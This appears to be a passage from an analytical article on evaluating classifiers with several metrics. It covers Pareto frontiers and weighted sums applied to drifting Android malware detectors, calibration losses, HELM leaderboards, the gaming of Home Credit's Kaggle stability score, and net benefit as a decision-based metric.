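On Hypercube, every method lost between 0.81 and 1.61 points of F1 a month, and the slope was negative for every seed. A straight line with DeepDrebin's slope of −1.23 and average F1 of 38.5% would fall from about 56% to 21%. Retraining did not stop the decline, even though the 400 labels covered a growing share of new apps as the number of new apps fell from 5,600 to 1,700 a month.

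The F1 of the worst month gave little information beyond the slope here. Because F1 fell fairly steadily, 48 of the 80 series of monthly results had their lowest value near the end, in October or November 2024. Ranking the methods by their worst month gave nearly the same order as ranking them by slope (rank correlation 0.92).

The confidence rankings, measured by failure AUROC, also got worse for 13 of the 16 combinations. For HCC with the pseudo-loss, failure AUROC fell from 0.62 in the first six months to 0.48 in the last six, so by then its errors tended to have slightly higher confidence than its correct predictions. With HCC's own probability, failure AUROC stayed at about 0.65. The decline in F1 was the same in both cases, so F1 alone would not have shown this difference.

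Transcendent did not make the classifiers more stable. All four versions gained 6 to 7 points of F1 by abstaining, more than any other combination, but their F1 fell about as fast as that of the classifiers they were built on, and their failure AUROC fell faster.

Workload was hard to control even with a new threshold each month. Thirteen combinations referred fewer apps than planned on average, and for 12 of these the shortfall grew over time. The fixed threshold was worse for most methods. With it, DeepDrebin referred 104 apps a month, compared with 333 with monthly updates and a target of 400. Part of the reason is that a fixed threshold tends to refer a fixed share of apps, so referrals fall when fewer apps arrive.

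### Older malware data sets

The decline was specific to Hypercube. Herzog and colleagues also tested five of the methods on three older collections of Android apps. One of these shares the name Transcendent with a system because the same researchers produced both. The table shows the results with 400 labels a month.

| Data set | Highest F1 | Lowest E-AURC | F1 slopes (points a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
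| Hypercube, 2022–2024 | DRMD, 43.5 | DeepDrebin, 4.53 | −1.61 to −0.81 |
| AndroZoo, 2020–2021 | HCC, 84.5 | Drebin with Transcendent, 0.63 | +0.67 to +1.87 |
| APIGraph, 2013–2018 | DeepDrebin with Transcendent, 92.9 | DeepDrebin, 0.40 | −0.01 to +0.08 |
| Transcendent, 2015–2018 | DeepDrebin, 89.9 | DeepDrebin, 0.66 | −0.12 to +0.01 |

On APIGraph and the Transcendent data, DeepDrebin or its conformal version led on both F1 and E-AURC, whatever the number of labels, and F1 was nearly flat. A team that chose by F1 alone would also have got a good confidence ranking. On AndroZoo, different models led on the two metrics, but with 50 labels a month the difference in E-AURC was tiny. HCC, with an F1 of 75.1%, had an E-AURC of 1.27 using the pseudo-loss, against a best value of 1.24.

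These results limit how far one can generalise from DRMD and DeepDrebin. DRMD was not tested on the older data, where including a classifier with a higher F1 and a worse ranking might have changed the results. But the contrast on Hypercube also depends on which classifiers are included. Five methods ran on all four data sets, a group that excludes both DRMD and RAMDA, another classifier with a higher F1. Among those five, the highest F1 on Hypercube was HCC's 39.1%, so choosing DeepDrebin for its ranking would have lowered F1 by only 0.6 points.

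Whether abstaining helped also depended on the data. DeepDrebin lost 7.4 points by abstaining on Hypercube but gained on all three older data sets. HCC with the pseudo-loss gained 4.1 points on Hypercube but lost 33.4 on AndroZoo with 400 labels a month. A company therefore cannot choose a confidence score based on someone else's benchmark and expect abstaining to help.

AndroZoo also provides the clearest example of a headline metric improving while the confidence ranking gets worse. With 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.81 points a month, but its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46. In the last six months, a random wrong prediction was slightly more likely than not to have higher confidence than a random correct one. Averaged over all months, the 50 least confident apps still contained 14.3% of the errors, compared with 4.6% for 50 apps chosen at random. With 400 labels a month,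 the same classifier's F1 rose about as fast, by 1.87 points a month, but its failure AUROC fell only from 0.78 to 0.75.

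## Comparing classifiers by Pareto analysis

In Herzog and colleagues' malware tests, DRMD had the highest F1 and DeepDrebin had the best confidence ranking. A security company that cares about both metrics has to choose between these classifiers, but it can first use Pareto analysis to rule out any classifier that is worse than another on at least one metric and better on none. The company can do this without deciding how important each metric is.

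One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of classifiers that no other candidate dominates. A company that has listed all the metrics it cares about has no reason to choose a classifier off the frontier, because another candidate dominates it.

With two metrics, one pass through a sorted list finds the frontier:

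1. Sort the classifiers by the first metric, best first. Within a tie, put the one with the better second metric first.
2. Keep the first classifier.
3. Go down the list and keep each classifier that does better on the second metric than every classifier above it.

The classifiers higher in the list are at least as good on the first metric, so a new one is kept only if it is better than all of them on the second. The exception is a classifier that equals a kept one on both metrics, which is also kept because neither dominates the other.

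### The frontier for F1 and E-AURC

Herzog and colleagues' main comparison covers 16 combinations of a classifier and a confidence score. The table sorts them by F1, which is given in percent. E-AURC, which measures the quality of the confidence ranking, is multiplied by 100, and lower values are better.

| Classifier and confidence score | F1 | E-AURC | Lowest E-AURC further up | On the frontier |
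|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.5 | 5.41 | – | yes |
| RAMDA | 41.5 | 6.15 | 5.41 | no |
| HCC, own probability | 39.1 | 5.36 | 5.41 | yes |
| HCC, pseudo-loss | 39.1 | 7.12 | 5.36 | no |
| DeepDrebin | 38.5 | 4.53 | 5.36 | yes |
| DeepDrebin with Transcendent (five-fold version) | 38.4 | 4.70 | 4.53 | no |
| The other ten | 26.8 to 38.3 | 4.87 to 8.20 | 4.53 | no |

RAMDA ranks second by F1 and DeepDrebin fifth. But DRMD beats RAMDA on both F1 and E-AURC, so a company that cares only about these two metrics has no reason to choose RAMDA. It might still choose DeepDrebin, which has the lowest E-AURC. Moving along the Pareto frontier from DRMD to HCC with its own probability lowers F1 by 4.4 points and improves E-AURC by only 0.05. Moving from there to DeepDrebin lowers F1 by another 0.6 points and improves E-AURC by 0.83.

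### Why no weighted sum selects HCC

Many teams would combine the two metrics in a weighted sum instead:

F1 − w × E-AURC

where w is the number of F1 points the team would give up to lower E-AURC by 1. DRMD beats DeepDrebin when its lead of 5.0 points in F1 outweighs its deficit of 0.88 in E-AURC, which means w < 5.0/0.88, or about 5.7. Above that, DeepDrebin wins.

HCC with its own probability doesn't score best at any w. It beats DRMD only if w is above 4.4/0.05 = 88, and it beats DeepDrebin only if w is below 0.6/0.83 = 0.72, so no w lets it beat both. On a plot of the two metrics, the straight line from DeepDrebin to DRMD has an E-AURC of 4.64 at HCC's F1 of 39.1. HCC's E-AURC is 5.36, which puts it on the worse side of the line, where a point can't have the best weighted sum.

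Such gaps are common. In *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis*, Hsiao, Xu and colleagues (2011) studied points scattered at random over a square, with the two coordinates as the criteria. They proved that, with many points, weighted sums find on average between one half and five sixths of the frontier. The share was about 0.7 in their simulations. A frontier point that no weights can select may therefore have arisen by chance.

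Hsiao and colleagues count the missed points as a weakness of weighted sums, and for some users they are. Among the 16, HCC is the right choice for a company that wants the best confidence ranking with an F1 of at least 39.

There is also a case for ignoring HCC. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents by accuracy and cost, and draws the frontier with straight lines between agents, because an operator can send a random 30% of tasks to one agent and the rest to another to get an accuracy and a cost in between. An agent on the worse side of such a line is therefore no better than a mixture of two others. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) requires the same kind of frontier.

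The argument also applies to the malware classifiers, because their F1 and E-AURC are averages over months. A company that used DRMD in a random 12% of months and DeepDrebin in the others could expect an F1 of 39.1 and an E-AURC of 4.64, so it would match HCC on F1 and easily beat it on E-AURC. But each classifier selects its own 400 apps a month for labelling, so keeping both up to date could take analysts twice as long.

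In separate runs with 50, 100 and 200 labels a month, DeepDrebin beat HCC with its own probability on both metrics every time. HCC is therefore more likely to be on the frontier by luck than because it is a good classifier that weighted sums miss.

### How the frontier grows with each metric

When Herzog and colleagues added a third metric, the monthly slope of F1, seven of the 16 combinations were on the frontier. The four new ones were RAMDA, the random forest, CADE with its own probability, and the single-fold version of DeepDrebin with Transcendent. The last one's place on the frontier depends on digits that the published table leaves out. If slopes are rounded to two decimals, it has the same slope as DeepDrebin, −1.23 points a month, and DeepDrebin would dominate it.

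Apart from exact ties, adding a metric can only add classifiers to a Pareto frontier. A long frontier doesn't necessarily mean that the metrics conflict, so it helps to compare its length with the length expected if the metrics were independent.

Suppose n classifiers have independent random ranks on two metrics. Sort them by the first, best first. The classifier in place k is on the frontier if it has the best second metric among the first k. Each of these k classifiers is equally likely to be the best, so the probability is 1/k. The expected size of the frontier is therefore the harmonic number

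H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

which is 3.4 for n = 16.

With three metrics, sort by the first again. The classifier in place k is on the frontier if none of those above it dominates it on the other two metrics, in other words if it is on the two-metric frontier of the first k classifiers. That frontier has H(k) members on average, and each of the k classifiers is equally likely to be one of them, so the probability is H(k)/k. The expected size is

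H(1)/1 + H(2)/2 + … + H(n)/n

which is 6.5 for n = 16. The same step gives the values for more metrics. Bentley, Kung and colleagues (1978) treat the general problem in *On the average number of maxima in a set of vectors and applications*.

| Number of metrics | Expected frontier among 16 unrelated classifiers | Herzog and colleagues' frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 4 | 9.5 | – |
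| 5 | 11.9 | – |

Pareto frontiers of three and seven classifiers are about as large as random scores would produce, so they are not evidence that a high F1 comes at the expense of the confidence ranking or of stability. With five unrelated metrics, a team would rule out only four of its 16 candidates on average.

The comparison with chance is only rough because the 16 combinations are not independent. The two versions of HCC share all their predictions, and so do the two versions of CADE. Removing the worse-ranked version of each leaves 14 combinations and lowers the frontier sizes expected by chance to 3.3 and 6.1, but it doesn't change the actual frontiers.

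Correlation is a more direct test of a trade-off. If F1 and E-AURC ranked the 16 classifiers in the same order from best to worst, the frontier would contain only one classifier, and if they ranked them in opposite orders, it would contain all 16. In the published figures, the rank correlation between doing well on F1 and doing well on E-AURC is about −0.1, which is close to zero. A company therefore can't expect a classifier with a high F1 to also have a good confidence ranking, but the figures don't suggest that it has to sacrifice one for the other.

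A classifier off the frontier may still be the best on a metric that the analysis left out. DeepDrebin beat its five-fold version with Transcendent on F1, E-AURC and the slope of F1. But the version with Transcendent had the highest F1 of all the classifiers on the predictions it did not refer to analysts.

### Differences too small to trust

HCC with its own probability is on the two-metric frontier only because its E-AURC is 0.05 lower than DRMD's. The difference is about five avoidable errors per 10,000 accepted predictions, averaged over all coverages, and another sample of apps could easily reverse it.

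A team can check this with a bootstrap. It draws apps at random from the test set, putting each one back, until the new sample is as large as the original. It then recalculates both metrics for all the classifiers on this sample, notes which classifier dominates which, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The share of samples in which DRMD dominates HCC is the bootstrap probability of dominance. Every classifier has to be tested on the same samples, since an unusually hard sample is hard for all of them. Apps from the same month or malware family resemble each other, so drawing whole months or families is safer. The team can also draw a random seed each time to include the effect of retraining.

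Herzog and colleagues do not test their frontier in this way, and they say that their metrics do not establish statistical superiority. An example with invented standard errors shows how much sampling error could matter. Suppose the difference in E-AURC between HCC and DRMD has a standard error of 0.2. HCC's lead of 0.05 is then a quarter of a standard error, and DRMD would have the lower E-AURC in about 40% of samples. DRMD's lead of 4.4 points in F1 would presumably hold across samples, so DRMD would also dominate HCC in about 40% of them. If HCC's lead of 0.6 points in F1 over DeepDrebin has a standard error of 1 point, DeepDrebin would dominate HCC in about 27% of samples. If we treat the two events as independent, at least one of them would happen, and HCC would be off the frontier, in 1 − 0.60 × 0.73 = 56% of samples.

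The runs with fewer labels give a cruder check, because their results differ from the main comparison not only by chance but also because every classifier had less labelled data to learn from. The table gives the published F1 and E-AURC values for each classifier on the frontier.

| Labels a month | DRMD | DeepDrebin with Transcendent (five-fold version) | DeepDrebin | HCC, own probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
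| 50 | 33.1, 5.70 | 31.4, 4.95 | – | – |
| 100 | 36.0, 5.50 | 33.4, 4.85 | – | – |
| 200 | 40.2, 5.53 | 35.5, 4.77 | 35.4, 4.69 | – |
| 400 | 43.5, 5.41 | – | 38.5, 4.53 | 39.1, 5.36 |

DRMD is on all four frontiers, as is DeepDrebin, either with or without Transcendent. HCC is on one. All four frontiers therefore offer a choice between a higher F1 and a better confidence ranking, but the version of DeepDrebin varies. With 400 labels, the version with Transcendent missed the frontier by 0.1 points of F1 and 0.17 of E-AURC, so keeping only the classifiers on the frontier would discard one that led on E-AURC in the runs with 50 labels.

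A statistically significant difference may be too small to matter. With enough apps, even a difference of 0.05 in E-AURC would be significant. A team can therefore set a minimum meaningful difference for each metric, and discard a classifier if another is meaningfully better on one metric and not meaningfully worse on any. With minimums of 0.5 points for F1 and 0.1 for E-AURC, HCC is discarded because DRMD is 4.4 points better on F1 and only 0.05 worse on E-AURC, which leaves DRMD and DeepDrebin.

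Small differences can add up, however. Suppose three classifiers have F1 scores of 38, 39 and 40 and E-AURCs of 5.00, 5.08 and 5.16. The team discards the first in favor of the second, then the second in favor of the third. The remaining classifier's E-AURC is 0.16 worse than the first one's, which is more than the team said it would ignore. Before discarding a classifier for good, the team should compare it with the ones it is keeping.

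### Hypervolume

Researchers sometimes summarize a whole frontier with one number, for instance to compare two training methods that each produce many classifiers. A common choice is hypervolume, the area (or volume, with more than two metrics) between the frontier and a reference point that is at least as bad as every classifier of interest. A larger hypervolume means a better frontier. A classifier's contribution is the amount by which the hypervolume shrinks without it.

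Take the worst values among the 16 combinations as the reference point, an F1 of 26.8 and an E-AURC of 8.20. Going along the frontier from DeepDrebin to HCC and DRMD, the hypervolume is

(38.5 − 26.8) × (8.20 − 4.53) + (39.1 − 38.5) × (8.20 − 5.36) + (43.5 − 39.1) × (8.20 − 5.41) = 56.9.

Without HCC, the hypervolume would fall by 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. A classifier that is on the frontier only because of a tiny difference thus adds hardly anything to the hypervolume, which is an advantage over counting the frontier's members.

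But the contributions of the other two depend on choices that have nothing to do with malware.

| Reference point and scale | DRMD's contribution | DeepDrebin's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of 26.8, E-AURC of 8.20 | 12.3 | 9.7 |
| F1 of 0, E-AURC of 8.20 | 12.3 | 32.0 |
| F1 of 26.8, E-AURC of 8.20, with E-AURC on a logarithmic scale | 1.83 | 1.97 |

DRMD contributes more in the first row and DeepDrebin in the other two. Changing the units, say from percentages to fractions, multiplies every contribution by the same factor, so the order stays the same. Moving the reference point or taking logarithms can change the order. Neither affects dominance, which depends only on which of two values is better. Hypervolume reduces the comparison to a single number by reintroducing weights, which are harder to see than the w in a weighted sum.

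### Selecting on error rate and ECE

Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, compare image classifiers on Pareto plots of error rate against ECE. They select the best model from the plot and break ties with an ECE calculated class by class. They object to the Brier score as a combined measure of accuracy and calibration because accuracy often dominates it. Their training loss adds an "unknown" class, to which a network can assign probability when its prediction is uncertain.

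A plot alone does not determine which loss is best. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, three of the seven losses they compared are on the frontier for the VGG-16 network. They suggest choosing the point closest to the origin, where error rate and ECE are both 0, but this again ranks the losses by a single score.

| Training loss | Error rate (%) | ECE (%) | Distance from the origin | Distance if the error rate counts double |
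|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCL-SC | 27.59 | 11.91 | 30.05 | 56.5 |
| Focal loss | 28.07 | 7.48 | 29.05 | 56.6 |
| Socrates loss | 28.74 | 3.45 | 28.95 | 57.6 |

Socrates loss wins narrowly, but if the error rate counts double, it comes last and CCL-SC comes first.

Even without explicit weights, the distance has a built-in exchange rate equal to the ratio of error rate to ECE. For Socrates loss on CIFAR-100, one point of error counts as much as 28.74/3.45, or about eight, points of ECE. On SVHN, an easier dataset of house-number images, Socrates loss has an error rate of 2.75% and an ECE of 2.49%, so a point of each counts about the same. As with F1, the exchange rate depends on how hard the task is, but it should depend on what the user needs.

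The frontier also depends on which candidates a team includes. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues compared the seven losses on seven combinations of data set and network, and Socrates loss is on the frontier in five combinations. They also report results for ordinary cross-entropy, and for both cross-entropy and Socrates loss with recalibration after training. With these added, Socrates loss without recalibration is on the frontier in only three. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, for example, cross-entropy followed by temperature scaling had an error rate of 27.90% and an ECE of 3.03%, both lower than with Socrates loss. Some of the other margins are tiny, such as 0.03 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Still, leaving out recalibration, a standard remedy that takes little compute, makes a new method look better than it is.

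### HELM and later leaderboards

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), is the best-known attempt to make evaluation on many metrics standard practice. It tested 30 models on 16 core tasks. The goal was to measure seven properties on every task: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. HELM did this for 98 of the 112 combinations of task and metric. Before HELM, models had on average been tested on only 18% of these tasks, and some well-known models had no task in common.

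HELM measured accuracy and calibration on the same tasks, and whether the two conflicted depended on the task. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, more accurate models were worse calibrated, while on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, they were better calibrated. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated, but the most accurate model was not always the most robust or the fairest.

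*When More Objectives Make Identification Easier* (2026), a later analysis of HELM data, also found few even trade-offs, in which one model is ahead on some criteria and the other is about equally far ahead on the rest. It used GPT-4's ratings of model answers on five criteria to compare six pairs of models on seven sets of prompts and on all the prompts together. Even trade-offs may be rare partly because GPT-4 gave all the ratings, since a judge's good overall impression of an answer may raise its rating on every criterion.

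According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark* (2026), HELM first ranked its models by mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over tasks. This avoids averaging metrics with different scales. In 2025 a successor, HELM Capabilities, switched to the mean score, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models are included.

If only the three malware classifiers on the Pareto frontier are included, each wins half of its comparisons on F1 and E-AURC, so they tie. Among all 16, their mean win rates are 0.87 for DeepDrebin, 0.73 for DRMD and 0.68 for HCC. The ranking of the three therefore depends on the other 13, which nobody should choose on these metrics.

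*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark* finds that the mean score is among the easiest ranking rules to manipulate, because large gains on a few tasks can be enough to change the ranking. To raise its win rate, by contrast, a model has to overtake competitors on many tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard for AI agents shows the frontier of accuracy and cost. They ran nine models, some at two levels of reasoning effort, on nine benchmarks. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one benchmark, so on the other eight a buyer could get at least the same accuracy for less money. They call the frontier sparse because, on average, less than a third of the models were on it. But even if accuracy and cost were unrelated, an ordinary frontier for the 12 versions they tested would have an average of H(12) = 3.1 members, or about a quarter.

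Measuring tokens used instead of dollars spent changed the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the dollar frontier for one of eight benchmarks and on the token frontier for three. The price of another model, o3, had fallen by 80% since its release, so a dollar frontier can go out of date even if the models don't change.

### Choosing from the frontier

After drawing the frontier, the company in the malware example still has to choose between DRMD and DeepDrebin. One way is to decide whether lowering E-AURC by 1 is worth more than 5.7 points of F1. If it is, the company should choose DeepDrebin, and otherwise DRMD. But few people have a sense of what a point of E-AURC is worth, and a company that knows what its errors cost would do better to compare expected costs directly.

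Minimum requirements are easier to discuss with the people who will use the classifier. The company sets a limit on one metric and, among the classifiers that meet it, chooses the one that scores best on the other. If the limit on E-AURC is 5.0, it chooses DeepDrebin; if the limit is 5.4, HCC; and if it is 5.5, DRMD. The choice can be very sensitive to the limit. DRMD has an E-AURC of 5.41, so enforcing a limit of 5.40 would exclude it and lower F1 by 4.4 points. A team that sets such a limit should also look at the classifiers that just fail it, and ask whether the limit reflects a real need or is only a round number.

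## Whether more metrics solve the problem

Setting minimum requirements only works if a team has the right metrics, and the usual advice is to report many of them. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recommends a "slate" of metrics and warns against reducing them to a single score. One of its examples is diversity at technology companies, where hiring rates mean little without data on who gets promoted and who leaves.

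The advice to evaluate classifiers with a set of metrics assumes that the set covers the failures that matter, that several metrics are harder to game than one, and that the team chooses the set before it sees the results.

### Six of seven metrics favour the less profitable classifier

*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana, 2022) describes an imaginary factory that makes electronic components, half long-lasting and half short-lived. The short-lived ones are more powerful and go into expensive devices, but they cause extreme damage in a device that needs a long-lasting one. The factory tests two classifiers, here called X and Y.

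| Component and label | Share with X | Share with Y | Gain per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lasting, labelled long-lasting | 0.27 | 0.43 | 15 |
| Long-lasting, labelled short-lived | 0.23 | 0.07 | −35 |
| Short-lived, labelled short-lived | 0.35 | 0.32 | 165 |
| Short-lived, labelled long-lasting | 0.15 | 0.18 | −335 |
| Average gain | 3.5 | −3.5 | |

The developers calculate seven metrics, with long-lasting components as the positive class. Specificity is the share of negative cases that a classifier labels correctly, and the Fowlkes–Mallows index is the geometric mean of precision and recall.

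| Metric | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Precision | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Fowlkes–Mallows index | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The developers recommend Y because it beats X on six of the seven metrics, mostly by a wide margin. But Y loses 3.5 units per component, while X earns 3.5.

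In every 100 components, Y correctly labels 16 more long-lasting ones than X does, which is worth 16 × (15 + 35) = 800 units. But Y also mislabels 3 more short-lived ones, which loses 3 × (165 + 335) = 1,500 units. Mislabeling a short-lived component costs ten times as much as mislabeling a long-lasting one, and Y would be the better choice only if that ratio were below 16/3, or about 5.3.

The manager can't solve this by switching to specificity, the only metric on which X scores better. Dyrland and colleagues give another set of payoffs in which mistakes about short-lived components still matter more, but Y earns 7.3 units per component and X only 4.7. They also turn the original example into a medical one by adding 335 to each payoff and treating the results as months of life. Patients then live 338.5 months on average with X and 331.5 with Y, though Y still scores better on six of the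 seven metrics.

Recall, specificity and the 50% prevalence are enough to reconstruct all four shares in the first table, so the other five of the seven metrics add no information about the labels. The developers lacked the payoffs, which no further metric calculated from the same four shares could have supplied.

Dyrland and colleagues conclude that the only acceptable metric multiplies the share of cases with each outcome by that outcome's payoff and adds the results. Precision, F1 and the Matthews coefficient can't be written as such a sum with fixed payoffs, so they show that none of these metrics ranks every pair of classifiers correctly on any task. Their conclusion assumes that the harm from each error doesn't depend on how many other errors there are. If analysts stop reading alarms because too many are false, the thousandth false alarm does more harm than the first, and a sum with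 fixed payoffs is wrong too.

### Failures that all the metrics miss

Several metrics can also fail together because they all use the same faulty labels. Thomas and Uminsky describe a 2017 study in which Mullainathan and Obermeyer examined which items in a medical record best predict a stroke. Among the strongest predictors were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a cause. The data recorded who had seen a doctor, had the right tests and received the billing code for a stroke, rather than who had actually had one. The model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care. Its AUROC, calibration and F1 would all have used the same billing codes, so good results on all three would not have revealed the problem.

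A prediction can also change the outcome that researchers later use to check it. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% risk of dying. Their doctors judge treatment futile and withhold it, and 80 die. The model looks perfectly calibrated. But if only 50 would have died with treatment, using the model led to 30 more deaths. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call such cases harmful self-fulfilling prophecies, and show that a model can harm patients even if its discrimination or calibration is good after deployment. They argue for evaluating how a model affects treatment decisions and patients' health.

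Thomas and Uminsky want teams to combine a slate of metrics with qualitative accounts and to involve the people the system affects most. They don't claim that a slate can be complete. They quote the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that nobody can know in advance everything users will experience, or therefore which metrics would capture it.

### The Home Credit stability score

Thomas and Uminsky rely on a 2009 article in *Harvard Business Review* by Andrew Likierman for the claim that several metrics are harder to game. The article's examples are the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, and the telecommunications company SoftBank, which measures performance over three time horizons. Thomas and Uminsky do not compare gaming before and after either change.

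More metrics can plausibly expose some kinds of gaming. When England set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff. A count of cancelled operations would have exposed this. Extra metrics from the same hospitals are less useful against misreporting, and an independent survey helped more in this case. According to the official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they were.

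A 2024 competition on Kaggle shows how adding metrics can create a new way to cheat. The lender Home Credit wanted a model that predicts loan defaults and stays reliable over time. It measured performance by the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUROC − 1, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score combined three metrics:

score = mean weekly Gini + 88 × min(0, slope) − 0.5 × standard deviation of the residuals

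The slope is taken from the best-fitting straight line through the weekly Ginis, and the residuals are each week's distance from that line. A falling Gini lowers the score, but a rising one earns no bonus. Two sources give the formula with the mean: *Kaggle Home Credit 暂停评测 & 评分讨论* (Coggle数据科学, 2024), a Chinese blog post that reproduces the metric's code, and *Predicting Loan Default* (Medina and Kong, 2024), a training project on the same data. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) gives a maximum instead, probably by mistake.

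Suppose a classifier's Gini falls in a straight line from 0.70 in week 0 to 0.50 in week 100. Its mean is 0.60, its slope is −0.002 and its residuals are 0, so it scores 0.60 − 0.176 = 0.424. A second classifier with a Gini of 0.50 in every week scores higher, at 0.50, even though its Gini is lower than the first classifier's in every week except the last, when the two are equal.

An entrant could therefore gain by making a model worse in the early weeks, for example by adding random noise to its scores for those loans. Flattening a straight decline of size D over T weeks lowers the mean by D/2 and removes a penalty of 88 × D/T. This raises the total whenever the test period is shorter than 176 weeks. In the example, slightly lowering the Gini of any single week up to week 40 raises the sum of the first two terms, as long as the slope stays negative.

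In Weights & Biases' *Creating a predictive models to assess the risk of mortgage clients*, a competitor recounts that participants adjusted their scores on the test cases to cancel the slope penalty. The organisers suspended scoring in February 2024. According to Coggle's post, they said they would change the test data so that a model would see only the past, as it would in production. Hiding later weeks makes the manipulation harder to fine-tune, but an entrant who knows the date can still deliberately make worse predictions for the early weeks.

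The organisers also considered other formulas, looking for one that was easy to read, was related to the existing metric and did not depend on the competition's data. Two proposals from participants show how much the choice of formula matters.

One metric was the mean Gini minus 0.90 times its standard deviation. The declining classifier would score 0.548 and the flat one 0.50, which is the right order. But lowering the Gini in an unusually good week can still reduce the standard deviation enough to raise the score. In the example, lowering it in any one of the first 18 weeks would do this.

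The other proposal took four-week averages and raised their logarithms to the 69th power, so that the worst stretch dominates the result. The result is hard to read, but no one can improve it by making a week worse. Medina and Kong's slides of 26 April, two months after the suspension, still included the formula with the slope.

Thomas and Uminsky could reply that Home Credit combined its metrics into one score, which they warn against. If it had reported the metrics separately, everyone would have seen the mean fall from 0.60 to 0.50. But the flat classifier would still have the better slope, so neither classifier would dominate the other on a Pareto plot of mean and slope. A lender that required a slope of at least 0 would have to choose the flat one. The slope is a bad metric of stability even on its own, because it can improve when no week's score does. A classifier's score in its worst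 month cannot improve that way.

### A noisy stability metric

The slope penalty also made the score very noisy. With 27 weeks of data and equal, independent noise in each week, the term 88 × slope varies about 11 times as much as the mean Gini. A team that picks the model with the best score is therefore choosing largely by luck, even if nobody is gaming the metric.

Tan's experiments show the effect on the same data. Tan added three learned features to a simple credit model and tested it on weeks 65 to 91. The features raised the stability score by 0.22 to 0.30, depending on the random seeds, but all the confidence intervals included 0. In one run, the gain was 0.22 with an interval from −0.18 to 0.57. Tan then submitted the models to Kaggle, which still scores late entries on hidden weeks after the training data ends. On the private part of that test set, the features lowered the score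 from 0.209 to 0.044 with one seed and to 0.137 with another.

A later week-by-week analysis suggested why. In weeks 65 to 77, the extra features slowed the weekly Gini's decline, but in weeks 78 to 91 the simple model recovered while the model with the extra features stayed flat. A single slope over all 27 weeks hid this difference. The component meant to measure stability was therefore wrong about the following weeks.

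### Choosing the metrics after seeing the results

A long list of metrics gives a team more results to pick from. Suppose a new method is no better than its rival, and each of seven metrics is equally likely to favour either method, independently of the others. If the team names three metrics in advance, the chance that all three favour its method is 1 in 8. If it calculates all seven before choosing which three to report, the chance that it can find three favourable ones is 99 in 128, or about 77%. Metrics calculated from the same confusion matrix tend to agree, which reduces this difference but does not eliminate it.

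Redundant metrics can give a false impression of agreement. A developer who preferred X in the factory example could report its higher specificity, its lower false positive rate and its smaller number of false positives. These look like three arguments for X, but they all express the same fact. Adding a duplicate metric can change the result of a majority vote or an average, but not the Pareto frontier, because a classifier that is at least as good as another on a metric is also at least as good on its duplicate.

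The metrics a summary omits can matter more than those it includes. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification*, a review of AI for type 2 diabetes, tabulates selected results from eight studies. The entry for Peng and colleagues includes AUROC, accuracy, recall, F1, the Brier score, a calibration test and a decision curve. The entry for Adams and colleagues has an AUROC but no accuracy, recall, specificity or F1. Because the table is selective, the review may have left out some metrics that the studies reported.

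In the same table, a model by Riveros Perez and Avella-Molano has a recall of 11.6%, so it misses almost nine in ten people with diabetes, despite an AUROC of 0.817 and an accuracy of 85.0%. The table gives no F1 for this model. If its other figures come from the same test set, they imply a prevalence of about 15%, a precision of 0.52 and an F1 of only 0.19. At that prevalence, labelling everyone healthy would give an accuracy of 84.8%.

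Calibration is often missing too, as Balch and colleagues found in medicine and Lehmann and colleagues in work on satellite images.

Teams can prevent selective reporting by writing down the metrics, and the result that would count as success, before training. Tan did this for the main comparisons, and reported the Kaggle result even though it contradicted the internal one. But fixing a metric in advance has a drawback if other people are competing on it. Home Credit published its formula at the start, as a fair competition must, which gave entrants time to find its weakness. A list written in advance also can't cover failures that nobody expected. A team that discovers such a failure should add a metric for it and say that it was added later.

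### Net benefit

The alternative to adding metrics is to start from the decision and build one number for it. Tran and Nguyen (2026), who work at the lender Mcredit in Hanoi, point out in *How High Does Your Gini Need to Be?* that a lender cannot tell from a Gini alone whether a model is good enough for its business. They reverse the usual order, starting with the business targets and deriving the minimum Gini from them.

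In medicine, the best-known number of this kind is net benefit. It counts true positives and subtracts false positives at an exchange rate that follows from the threshold:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of cases and t is the threshold probability. By the cost rule, a threshold of t means that one false negative is as bad as (1 − t)/t false positives, so each false positive cancels t/(1 − t) of a true positive.

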